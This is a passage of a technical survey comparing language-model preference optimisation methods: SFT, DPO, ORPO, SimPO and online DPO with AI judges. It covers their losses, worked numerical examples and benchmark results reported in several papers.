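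Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. A student that is right 70% of the time can improve by learning from two teachers that are right 60% and 53% of the time. Moving towards the better teacher alone could pull the student away from the true direction. The difference between the two teachers' directions, better minus worse, points partly towards the true direction. The rest of the difference is error, but in many dimensions it is usually almost unrelated to the student's errors. Training for too long still makes the student learn the teachers' mistakes.

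These results suggest that preference optimisation can add something to SFT while mostly redistributing probability among the model's possible answers. A model that improves after training on pairs of weak answers can't be copying the improvement from either one, so training probably makes it more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

### How good do the chosen answers need to be?

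Pan and colleagues come to nearly the opposite conclusion about data. In their experiments, DPO's results changed little when they varied the quality of the rejected answers, but improved consistently when the chosen answers were better, even if the gap between chosen and rejected stayed the same. They consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write answers much better than the chosen ones, but their formula allows this when β is small, and Geng and colleagues observed it.

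The two sets of results may be partly compatible. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. If the gaps in Pan and colleagues' data were mostly larger than that, making the rejected answers worse would have had little effect. The results still conflict on the chosen answers. In Geng and colleagues' tests, improving the chosen answers made little further difference once they were as good as those of the model in training.

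SFT depended far more on answer quality than DPO did. It helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the Tülu model, and it helped more as the answers improved. But SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved the Tülu model less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The setup favours DPO, because Geng and colleagues used DPO's best result for each model that supplied chosen answers, and the Tülu model had already been through SFT on strong answers.

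DPO also did worse than no further training in two cases, where the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the Tülu model's own, and DPO made both less likely. SFT on the same chosen answers would have been better.

### Where SFT does as well

*Sequent-Prover* gives one example in which comparisons were redundant. On its harder test, further SFT with the same amount of computation improved consistency as much as DPO did.

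In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (March 2026), Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT alone, 89.46% with DPO alone and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO. Adding DPO after SFT gave about 73 more correct judgements on the 40,430 question pairs in the development set, and the researchers ran each method only once.

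This redundancy is real but almost inevitable, because the task has only two possible labels and rejecting one is the same as choosing the other. If z is the score of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, the SFT loss is −log σ(z). Feng and Yang's version of the DPO loss, which has no reference model, is −log σ(βz), so the two losses differ only in the factor β. But for an open-ended question, rejecting an answer rules out only one of countless alternatives.

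DPO helped more when the researchers used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. With LoRA, DPO raised accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%. Training all the parameters gave a larger improvement than adding DPO did, which supports the researchers' advice to put full SFT first for small models.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports a test on open-ended answers in which several teams built their own SFT and preference data. Adding DPO made almost no difference for one team. On 100 prompts from others, its SFT-only model won 11% of the comparisons and its SFT-plus-DPO model won 9%. In the rest, the models tied or both failed. On the team's own 50 prompts, the SFT-only model won 10% and the SFT-plus-DPO model won 12%. DPO helped another team, whose SFT-plus-DPO model won 40% to 22% on others' prompts. A preference stage can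 therefore add nothing after SFT on a good set of examples, but this depends on the data, and the samples are small enough to hide a modest gain.

Tajwar and colleagues cite another comparison where supervised and contrastive methods performed similarly on answers generated by language models. They suggest that the model was already likely to produce the best answers, as in their average-length experiment. If so, a preference stage is most likely to be redundant when SFT has already made good answers common.

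There is also a theoretical argument that comparisons are redundant with example answers. Pan and colleagues analyse a simplified form of online DPO, in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones, and find that it essentially reduces to SFT on the chosen answers. Roughly, if training pushes down the probability of random samples of the model's own answers with equal force, the effects cancel on average. In most online training, however, a judge decides which samples to reject, so training pushes down the worse answers and the effects don't cancel.

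### Merging the two stages

Hong and colleagues propose making the separate preference stage unnecessary by adding a comparison to SFT itself. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), starts from a base model and needs no reference policy. Its loss is

L_ORPO = L_SFT(y_c) − λ · log σ( log [ odds(y_c) / odds(y_r) ] ), where odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

P(y) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so it doesn't shrink as answers get longer. Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.6 for the rejected one. Their odds are 1 and 1.5, and the unweighted comparison term is −log 0.4, or 0.92. At λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, this term adds 0.09 to a per-token SFT loss of 0.69. Most of the loss therefore still comes from imitation, with a small penalty if the rejected answer is too likely.

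The researchers compared ORPO with SFT on the chosen answers and with SFT followed by DPO. These are ORPO's win rates:

| Model size | Dialogues: against SFT | Dialogues: against SFT + DPO | UltraFeedback: against SFT | UltraFeedback: against SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 84% | 42% | 73% | 49% |
| 350 million | 83% | 49% | 81% | 51% |
| 1.3 billion | 78% | 71% | 69% | 58% |

ORPO did about as well as the two-stage method with the smaller models and better with the largest, which suggests that a separate stage may be redundant. The results also support training on comparisons, because ORPO learns from rejected answers and easily beat SFT, which does not use them. The judge was a reward model trained on the same preference data, so it probably favours every method that learned from the pairs.

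With larger models, the two-stage baseline of SFT followed by DPO may have been weak. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, won 0.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after SFT and 0.8% after DPO, compared with 6.4% after ORPO. With Llama-2-7B, the SFT and DPO runs produced answers that the researchers could not evaluate.

### Why SFT usually comes first

A preference pair shows which of two answers is better but not how much probability either should have. A policy can therefore minimise the DPO loss while mostly giving answers outside the pair. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* contrasts this with SFT, which pushes all the probability onto the chosen answer. SFT trains the model to give roughly the right kind of answer, and comparisons can then refine its answers. SFT also provides better answers to compare, since comparing two outputs that both fail to answer the question reveals little.

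In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between SFT and preference data, including some with no SFT. They ran over 1,000 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters, on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. SFT alone was best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more data, a mixture did better, often with three preference pairs for each SFT example. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter allocated to SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters. The two kinds of data contained different answers, so the study compares ways to divide a data budget and doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

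Running DPO directly on a base model barely helped the smaller models on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarisation and following instructions but made only modest progress in mathematics, where SFT improved results steadily. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO improved mathematics results by 15% to 20%.

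They examined 50 mathematics answers by hand to find out why. The base model often gave just a word or phrase, even when its instructions asked for step-by-step working. DPO with 10,000 pairs encouraged some working but didn't teach the required format, which a short SFT stage did. Lowering β helped DPO slightly, which fits their explanation that the pull towards the base model discouraged the new style.

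Some methods need a separate SFT stage more than others. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO without SFT often failed to beat a large model trained only with SFT, whereas ORPO seemed to depend less on the SFT stage. This makes sense because ORPO's loss already includes an SFT term. Feng and Yang's DPO-only model did well, but it only had to choose between two labels and had no answer format to learn.

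### Forgetting the first stage

When preference optimisation follows SFT, it minimises only its own loss, so the model may lose some of what it learned during SFT. DPO's regularisation towards the SFT model doesn't fully prevent this, because it applies only to the preference data, whose prompts and answers may differ from those used in SFT.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that sequential training can fail in this way however long it runs. They construct datasets for which DPO followed by SFT always ends up a fixed distance from the best combination of the two losses. This order reverses the usual one, but it matters for developers who fine-tune an already aligned model. If training switches between the two losses at random, the gap shrinks towards zero.

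Fernando and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on 24,000 instruction examples written by GPT-4 and 6,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. They compared sequential training, apparently with SFT first, with three joint methods. "Mix" minimises a weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses at every step. ALRIGHT picks one loss at random for each step, and MAXRIGHT picks the one with the larger weighted gap from its best achievable value. The table gives the range of results over three ways of dividing the effort between SFT and DPO. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the chosen answer in the dialogue data.

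| Method | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72.7–73.2% | 57–66% |
| Mix | 72.3–73.5% | 82–88% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7–75.5% | 86–88% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4–74.2% | 84–87% |

Mix took up to 58% longer to run than sequential training, while the alternating methods added very little time. The similar MMLU scores suggest that the sequentially trained model lost little factual knowledge. It seems to have mainly lost the detailed style of the GPT-4 examples. When asked what goes in a tackle box, it began "Lures for fish. And stuff.", much like the casual answers in the dialogue data, while the jointly trained models gave full lists of equipment.

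The difference in win rates probably overstates the benefit of joint training. GPT-4 Turbo may favour answers in the style of GPT-4. The joint methods could also stop early once they reached a target, while sequential training had no such rule. Some of the damage may therefore have come from training too long on the dialogue data, which a developer could avoid by stopping DPO earlier.

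## How SimPO works without a reference model

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) does not use DPO's frozen reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) replaced it with a reward averaged over an answer's tokens and a fixed margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's.

### Building the loss

DPO's implicit reward is β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]. Dropping the reference leaves

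r(y) = β log π(y)

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) that DPO would use this reward if its reference gave every text the same probability. The reference term would then be a constant, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. But a log-probability falls with every extra token, so this reward penalises long answers. DPO subtracts the reference's log-probability, which also falls with each token, and this roughly corrects for length. Without a reference, a chosen answer that is much longer than the rejected one can get the higher reward only if the model makes its tokens unusually likely.

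The second step therefore divides by the number of tokens, |y|, as Hong and colleagues had already done in ORPO:

r(y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y)

The third step subtracts a target margin γ (gamma) from the difference between the two rewards. The loss is then

L_SimPO = − log σ( (β / |y_c|) · log π(y_c) − (β / |y_r|) · log π(y_r) − γ )

In SimPO, β only scales the reward. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2.0 to 2.5, much larger than DPO's usual 0.1, because log-probabilities averaged over tokens differ far less between responses than summed ones do.

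Take a pair in which the chosen answer is twice as long as the rejected one:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 100 |
| Log-probability | −180 | −100 |
| Average per token | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Reward at β = 2 | −1.8 | −2.0 |

The rejected answer's total log-likelihood is higher by 80, but the chosen answer has a slightly higher average log-likelihood per token. The chosen answer's reward is therefore higher by 0.2, and with a margin of γ = 1 the loss is −log σ(0.2 − 1), or about 1.17. Without the margin, it would be 0.60.

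To reach the margin, the two answers' average log-probabilities per token must differ by γ/β, which is 0.5 here. A typical token in the chosen answer would then be about 1.65 times as likely as a typical token in the rejected one. The loss at that point is 0.69 and keeps falling as the gap widens, so training continues past the margin. IPO's squared loss would start to rise if the gap grew past its target.

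The gradient resembles DPO's, but each answer's part is divided by its length:

∇L_SimPO = −β · s · [ ∇ log π(y_c) / |y_c| − ∇ log π(y_r) / |y_r| ]

where s = σ( r(y_r) − r(y_c) + γ )

In the example, the weight s is 0.69. With γ = 1, it would be 0.73 if the two averages were equal, and any pair in the wrong order has a higher weight than that. This removes a weakness of DPO, whose weight can fall almost to zero while a pair is still in the wrong order. It also means that SimPO trains hard on mislabelled pairs.

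### The mismatch between DPO's reward and generation

Meng and colleagues left the reference model out of SimPO's reward because a model uses only its own probabilities when it writes an answer, while DPO's reward also depends on the reference. After their DPO runs on UltraFeedback, the chosen answer had a higher average likelihood than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO's reward is the average log-likelihood multiplied by β, so it always ranks answers in the same order as their average likelihood. On held-out pairs, SimPO's reward also matched the preference labels more often than DPO's did.

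However, average likelihood is only a rough guide to what a model will write. Developers use it to rank candidates in beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the best. In ordinary sampling, the chance of producing an answer is its total probability, which is far higher for the rejected answer in the example. Chen and colleagues also found that higher ranking accuracy does not guarantee a higher win rate. The mismatch, though real, may not explain SimPO's better scores.

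### The 2024 results

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO in two set-ups. In the Base set-up, they fine-tuned a base model on UltraChat, a public set of about 200,000 conversations, and then trained it on the existing answers in UltraFeedback, most of which came from other models. In the Instruct set-up, they started from a released chat model, used it to generate five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used the reward model PairRM to pick the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one.

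These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

The term "SFT" is imprecise for the Instruct models, since their developers may already have trained them on preferences. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points with Llama-3-Base but by only 1.2 points, within the margin of error, with Llama-3-Instruct.

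Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for every method, which many earlier comparisons had not done. But they searched 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimPO's final settings were those with the best win rates on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2. Trying more settings gives a method more chances of a lucky score, so part of SimPO's lead may come from the search.

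Better preference labels also narrowed the gap between SimPO and DPO on some measures. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was still higher, at 53.7% against 48.2%, because its answers were shorter. Their best model, based on Gemma-2-9B, had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% with SimPO and 67.8% with DPO. The SimPO version rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, and in September 2024 it ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They don't report a Chatbot Arena rank for the DPO version.

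Later comparisons have been less favourable to SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method over at least six values of β and four learning rates, using Llama and Mistral models, and concluded that every alternative performed about as well as DPO or worse. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four Instruct set-ups. SimPO's length-controlled win rate is 2 to 10 points higher than DPO's in all four, but DPO has a slightly higher raw win rate in three.

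### Which parts of the loss matter

Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation and the margin in turn, and also added each of them to DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
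| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive answers. It also learned poorly from pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter, still giving the rejected answer the higher reward after training.

For Mistral-Base, adding length normalisation to DPO closed almost the whole gap to SimPO, so most of SimPO's benefit there came from averaging over tokens rather than from dropping the reference model. For Mistral-Instruct, the same change made DPO worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, in which chosen and rejected answers differed systematically in length for Base but not for Instruct.

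The margin helped less, perhaps because DPO already has one. Its loss can be rewritten as a comparison of the policy's own log-probabilities with a margin of

γ_ref = β log π_ref(y_c) − β log π_ref(y_r)

This margin varies by pair, from large when the reference already favours the chosen answer to negative when it favours the rejected one. SimPO replaces it with one constant for all pairs. Gupta and colleagues argue that a constant handles noisy data better, since the reference can be unreliable. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) suggests instead that a margin based on the reference makes training less sensitive to wrong labels. The gradient weights support this second view in one common case. If a label is wrong and the reference correctly favours the answer marked as rejected, DPO initially gives the pair a weight of 0.5, while SimPO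 gives it more than 0.73 at γ = 1.

Dropping the reference model also saves time and memory. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Base, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation. They acknowledge that computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance would remove the memory difference. Reusing those log-probabilities in several runs would also remove much of the time difference.

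### Mathematics and other tasks

The gains in chat came with losses elsewhere. An appendix to the SimPO paper gives scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, on MMLU, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions:

| Model and test | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base, GSM8K | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Base, MMLU | 64.9 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
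| Llama-3-Base, TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 53.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, GSM8K | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, MMLU | 67.1 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |

Both methods greatly reduced accuracy in mathematics, so the missing reference model can't be the only cause. Meng and colleagues suggest several explanations, including the training data, the settings, the prompt format used in the tests and likelihood displacement.

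Users of the released Llama 3 models also complained of lost abilities, so Meng and colleagues trained the model again at lower learning rates. They used a different test format, which is why the starting scores differ from those above:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
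| 1e-6 (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Halving the learning rate from 1e-6 preserved two thirds of the chat gain and almost all of the mathematical performance. The released model had the highest AlpacaEval score but the worst scores on the other two tests, so choosing a model by its chat win rate can hide a large loss elsewhere. Even at 1e-6, Gemma-2-9B's GSM8K score stayed at 87.4 and its MMLU score fell by only about a point. Meng and colleagues could not explain why the two models differed.

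With the relabelled Llama 3 data, adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. At least in this model, the lower learning rate was the better remedy.

### What keeps the model near its starting point

SimPO does not penalise the model for moving away from the SFT model, but Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence between the two on held-out chosen answers. They attribute this to a low learning rate, preference data that covers many subjects, and the ability of pretrained models to learn new material without forgetting the old. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but concede that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, where the loss is low but the answers are bad.

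Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, examine this risk by working out which objective SimPO corresponds to. They replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability:

maximise E[ r(y) ] + β · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

The best policy is then

π\*(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the earlier solution without π_ref. Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the SimPO loss without length normalisation or the margin. Çağatan and Akgün say those two parts are practical additions that don't follow from the theory.

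In the earlier example with three answers, the good answer started at 1%, and the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 raised it to 12%. The entropy version raises it to 84%, because it depends only on the rewards, not on the reference model's starting probabilities. It also removes the limit on how much a rare answer's probability can grow.

Without a reference model, SimPO's objective does not itself prevent the model from producing nonsense. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens are gibberish. At β = 0.1, a good answer's reward would have to exceed theirs by about 115 for it to be as likely as all of them together, and no realistic set of comparisons could teach a gap that large. The objective's optimum therefore poorly describes what SimPO produces. SimPO works because training starts from a good model and ends long before it reaches that optimum.

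Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Runs with a KL penalty were stable at a learning rate of 1e-6, but runs with the entropy bonus over-optimised. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed when the learning rate was lowered to 5e-8, at every bonus strength they tried. The smallest model trained well at 1e-7, but it did equally well without the bonus. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus rises as the policy's answers become less likely, so it can reward the drift.

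Unlike those experiments, a smaller one in the same paper tests SimPO itself, which learns from fixed pairs. At a learning rate of 1e-6, which works for DPO, Pythia-1B trained with SimPO over-optimised on the summarisation data for every margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made the problem worse. At 2e-7, SimPO performed well. The researchers ran each setting only once, on a single task, but the result agrees with the Llama 3 figures. Without a reference model, SimPO has no KL penalty, so it relies heavily on a low learning rate to limit over-optimisation.

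Ahrabian and colleagues seem to find the reverse. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF with many settings and tested it on prompts from Anthropic's dialogues. The best SimPO, DPO and length-normalised DPO models had similar reward-model scores, but SimPO's divergence from the SFT model was 21% lower than DPO's. Its shorter answers explain this difference, because the researchers summed the log-ratios over each answer and SimPO's answers were 23% shorter. Per token, SimPO had moved about as far as DPO. Length-normalised DPO stayed closer to the SFT model even per token, since its divergence was 26% lower than DPO's and its answers were only 16% shorter. SimPO was easier to tune and had better average results across settings, partly because many DPO runs barely improved on the SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues still recommend length-normalised DPO where drift could damage other abilities.

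SimPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. In the worked example, if the chosen answer's average log-probability falls from −0.90 to −1.20 and the rejected answer's falls from −1.00 to −1.90, the loss drops from 1.17 to 0.51 even though the chosen answer's total log-probability falls by 60. Gupta and colleagues report that both likelihoods usually fall. They think a moderate fall can help, and that SimPO gets good results because training stops after one pass through the data, before the fall becomes harmful. Their method, AlphaPO, changes the shape of the reward to control the fall, and improved on SimPO's results by a relative 7% to 10% with Mistral and Llama 3.

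*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that training SimPO to convergence is never feasible. DPO also relies on early stopping when each pair has a single label, but SimPO relies on it more because its loss has no term involving the starting model.

### Sensitivity to beta and gamma

The best settings for SimPO vary widely. Meng and colleagues used β = 2.5 and γ = 0.3 for Mistral-Instruct, β = 2 and γ = 1.6 for Mistral-Base, and β = 10 and γ = 3 for the relabelled Llama 3 data. The required gap in average log-probability, γ/β, was therefore 0.12, 0.8 and 0.3, respectively.

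Fan and colleagues measured the effect of γ by training Pythia-2.8B on two kinds of data. In low-gap pairs, the chosen and rejected answers have similar rewards, and in high-gap pairs the rewards are far apart. The third column below converts γ/β into how many times as likely a typical chosen token must be as a typical rejected one:

| Data and β | γ | Required ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
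| Low-gap, β = 2 | 6 | 20 | 3.2% |
| Low-gap, β = 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 46.9% |
| Low-gap, β = 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 49.5% |
| High-gap, β = 10 | 6 | 1.8 | 31.5% |
| High-gap, β = 10 | 3 | 1.3 | 30.7% |
| High-gap, β = 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 30.2% |

They conclude that the effect of γ depends on the data. That may be true, but β also differed between the two tests. Every ratio in the high-gap test was below 2, so none of its margins was as demanding as the one that ruined the low-gap model. The table is better evidence that an extreme γ/β is harmful. For example, Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a required ratio of about 150. This may partly explain why SimPO came last among the main offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, though it came first at 7 billion.

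Changing β also changes which pairs influence training most. Leaving the margin aside, a pair whose chosen answer leads by 0.5 per token has a gradient weight of 0.27 at β = 2 but only 0.007 at β = 10. If the rejected answer leads by the same amount, the weight rises from 0.73 to 0.993. A large β therefore gives almost no weight to pairs that are already clearly in the right order and concentrates training on those in the wrong order, which is useful only if their labels are right.

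Fan and colleagues' alternative, ξ-DPO, replaces β and γ with a single target. It divides the difference between the two average log-probabilities by the size of their sum, which gives 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05, for the worked pair. The target is a high percentile of these values in the starting model, so developers can compute it before training. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for low-gap data and the 99.9th for high-gap data, so developers still have to judge which kind they have. In the four Instruct set-ups, ξ-DPO's length-controlled win rates were 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO's.

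## Online and iterative preference optimisation

DPO and SimPO can train on a fixed set of answers. As training changes the model, those answers become less typical of what it generates, even if they came from the model in the first place. Online and iterative methods keep sampling new answers from the model and use a reward model or another language model to rank them.

### The training loop

A basic version of the loop has five steps:

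1. Take a batch of prompts and sample two or more answers to each from the current model.
2. Have a judge score or compare the answers.
3. Mark the best answer to each prompt as chosen and the worst as rejected.
4. Compute a preference loss, such as DPO's, on these pairs and update the model.
5. Return to step 1 with new prompts.

The judge is nearly always a model, because people can't compare answers as fast as training produces them. Step 4 treats the sampled answers as fixed text, so the loss and its gradient are the same as in offline training.

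Developers can also refresh the answers less often. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the options with a number s, which counts the parameter updates between refreshes:

| Training | Updates between refreshes |
|---|---|
| Online | 1 |
| Semi-online | From a few to about 100 |
| Iterative | At least one full pass through the prompts |
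| Offline | No refresh |

Whether to update the reference policy is a separate choice. Suppose that each round of training reaches its best policy and that the rewards stay the same. With a fixed reference, a second round changes nothing, because the best policy is still π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. If the first round's policy becomes the new reference, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, which gives

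π₂(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

Two rounds at β = 1 are therefore equivalent to one round at β = 0.5. In the earlier example with three answers, the good answer's probability would rise from 1% to 12% in the first round and to 59% in the second. Each update to the reference weakens the pull towards the SFT model, even though β stays the same.

### Online AI feedback

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used this loop to train PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. At each step they sampled two answers per prompt and used a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, to judge which was better. They ran the comparison with the answers in both orders and averaged the scores to cancel any bias toward either position.

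Human raters compared the result with offline DPO:

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpful dialogue | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60% | 36% | 4% |

On summaries, online IPO won 65% of comparisons with offline IPO and lost 4%. Offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

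These comparisons changed the labels as well as the answers, because offline DPO learned from human labels and online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's. The choice of judge mattered a great deal. With PaLM 2-L as judge, online DPO's summaries beat offline DPO's 82% of the time, according to Gemini Pro, a separate Google model. That fell to 47% with the smaller PaLM 2-S as judge and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the model in training. Training on fresh answers with a weak judge therefore worked less well than training on old answers with human labels, although online DPO still beat the SFT model 82% of the time with the weakest judge.

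A prompted judge is also easy to redirect. Guo and colleagues told it to prefer answers that were "helpful and very short", a change that would have required new labels with a trained reward model. The average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to 40, and human ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, still slightly above the SFT model's 3.19.

### Online and offline training on the same labels

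Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the difference in labels. They used four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, used it to relabel every pair, and treated its judgements as the true preferences.

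In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a judge of the same size learned from those pairs and then ranked fresh samples from the policy. Both used the IPO loss and started from the same SFT model. Tang and colleagues had trained that model on both answers in every pair, so those answers already resembled its outputs.

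Tang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against a fixed baseline, with the golden model as judge, and plotted it against the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model. In both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew, a sign of over-optimisation. At equal divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Poor offline tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings offline and only one online.

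They then tested five possible explanations. One was that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy saw the same answers and labels as the online one but did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy receives the same updates. So a pair seems to help most when the policy is likely to give those answers at that point in training. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the policy.

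Tang and colleagues also tested whether the stored answers were too poor by replacing them with much better ones from the final online policy. The offline policy trained on these barely improved on the SFT model. This resembles the cases in which Geng and colleagues' DPO runs failed because both answers were far better than the model's own.

The separate judges were also better than the offline policies at telling good answers from bad ones. Judges reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while the offline policies' implicit rewards peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, higher accuracy did not go with a higher win rate. The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies even though they classified slightly less than half of the stored pairs correctly.

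Likelihood displacement may partly explain this mismatch between classifying and writing. The stored chosen answers became less likely in every run, and the drop was largest in the offline runs. An online update acts on answers the policy has just produced, so it changes the policy's behaviour more directly.

The fourth explanation was that the gap comes from losses that compare two answers. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better answer in each pair, and the gap remained except on the Chatbot Arena data. With this loss, however, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. Timing may matter more for IPO because it also lowers the probability of the worse answers, which causes squeezing if the policy rarely gives them.

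The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. Offline training improved most reliably when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, which makes the data resemble data from the start of an online run. All of these models were small by current standards, and the golden model provided both the labels and the final evaluations.

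### How fresh samples help without new human labels

Tang and colleagues' result is puzzling because the online judge had learned from the same labels as the offline policy. A new sample from the policy contains no information about what people want, and the judge's verdict on it can only reflect, with some errors, what the judge learned from the original comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* connects this to the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data cannot add information about its original source. The puzzle doesn't arise for Guo and colleagues' main experiment, because PaLM 2-L was a source of additional information.

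The paper proves that online and offline training should produce the same policy under ideal conditions. These include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's own probabilities. It then compares the two in practice on Reddit summaries. The reward model and the offline policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human comparisons. For online DPO, the researchers sampled 25 answers to each prompt and paired the reward model's favourite with its least favourite. These are win rates against summaries written by people, with GPT-4o as judge:

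| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
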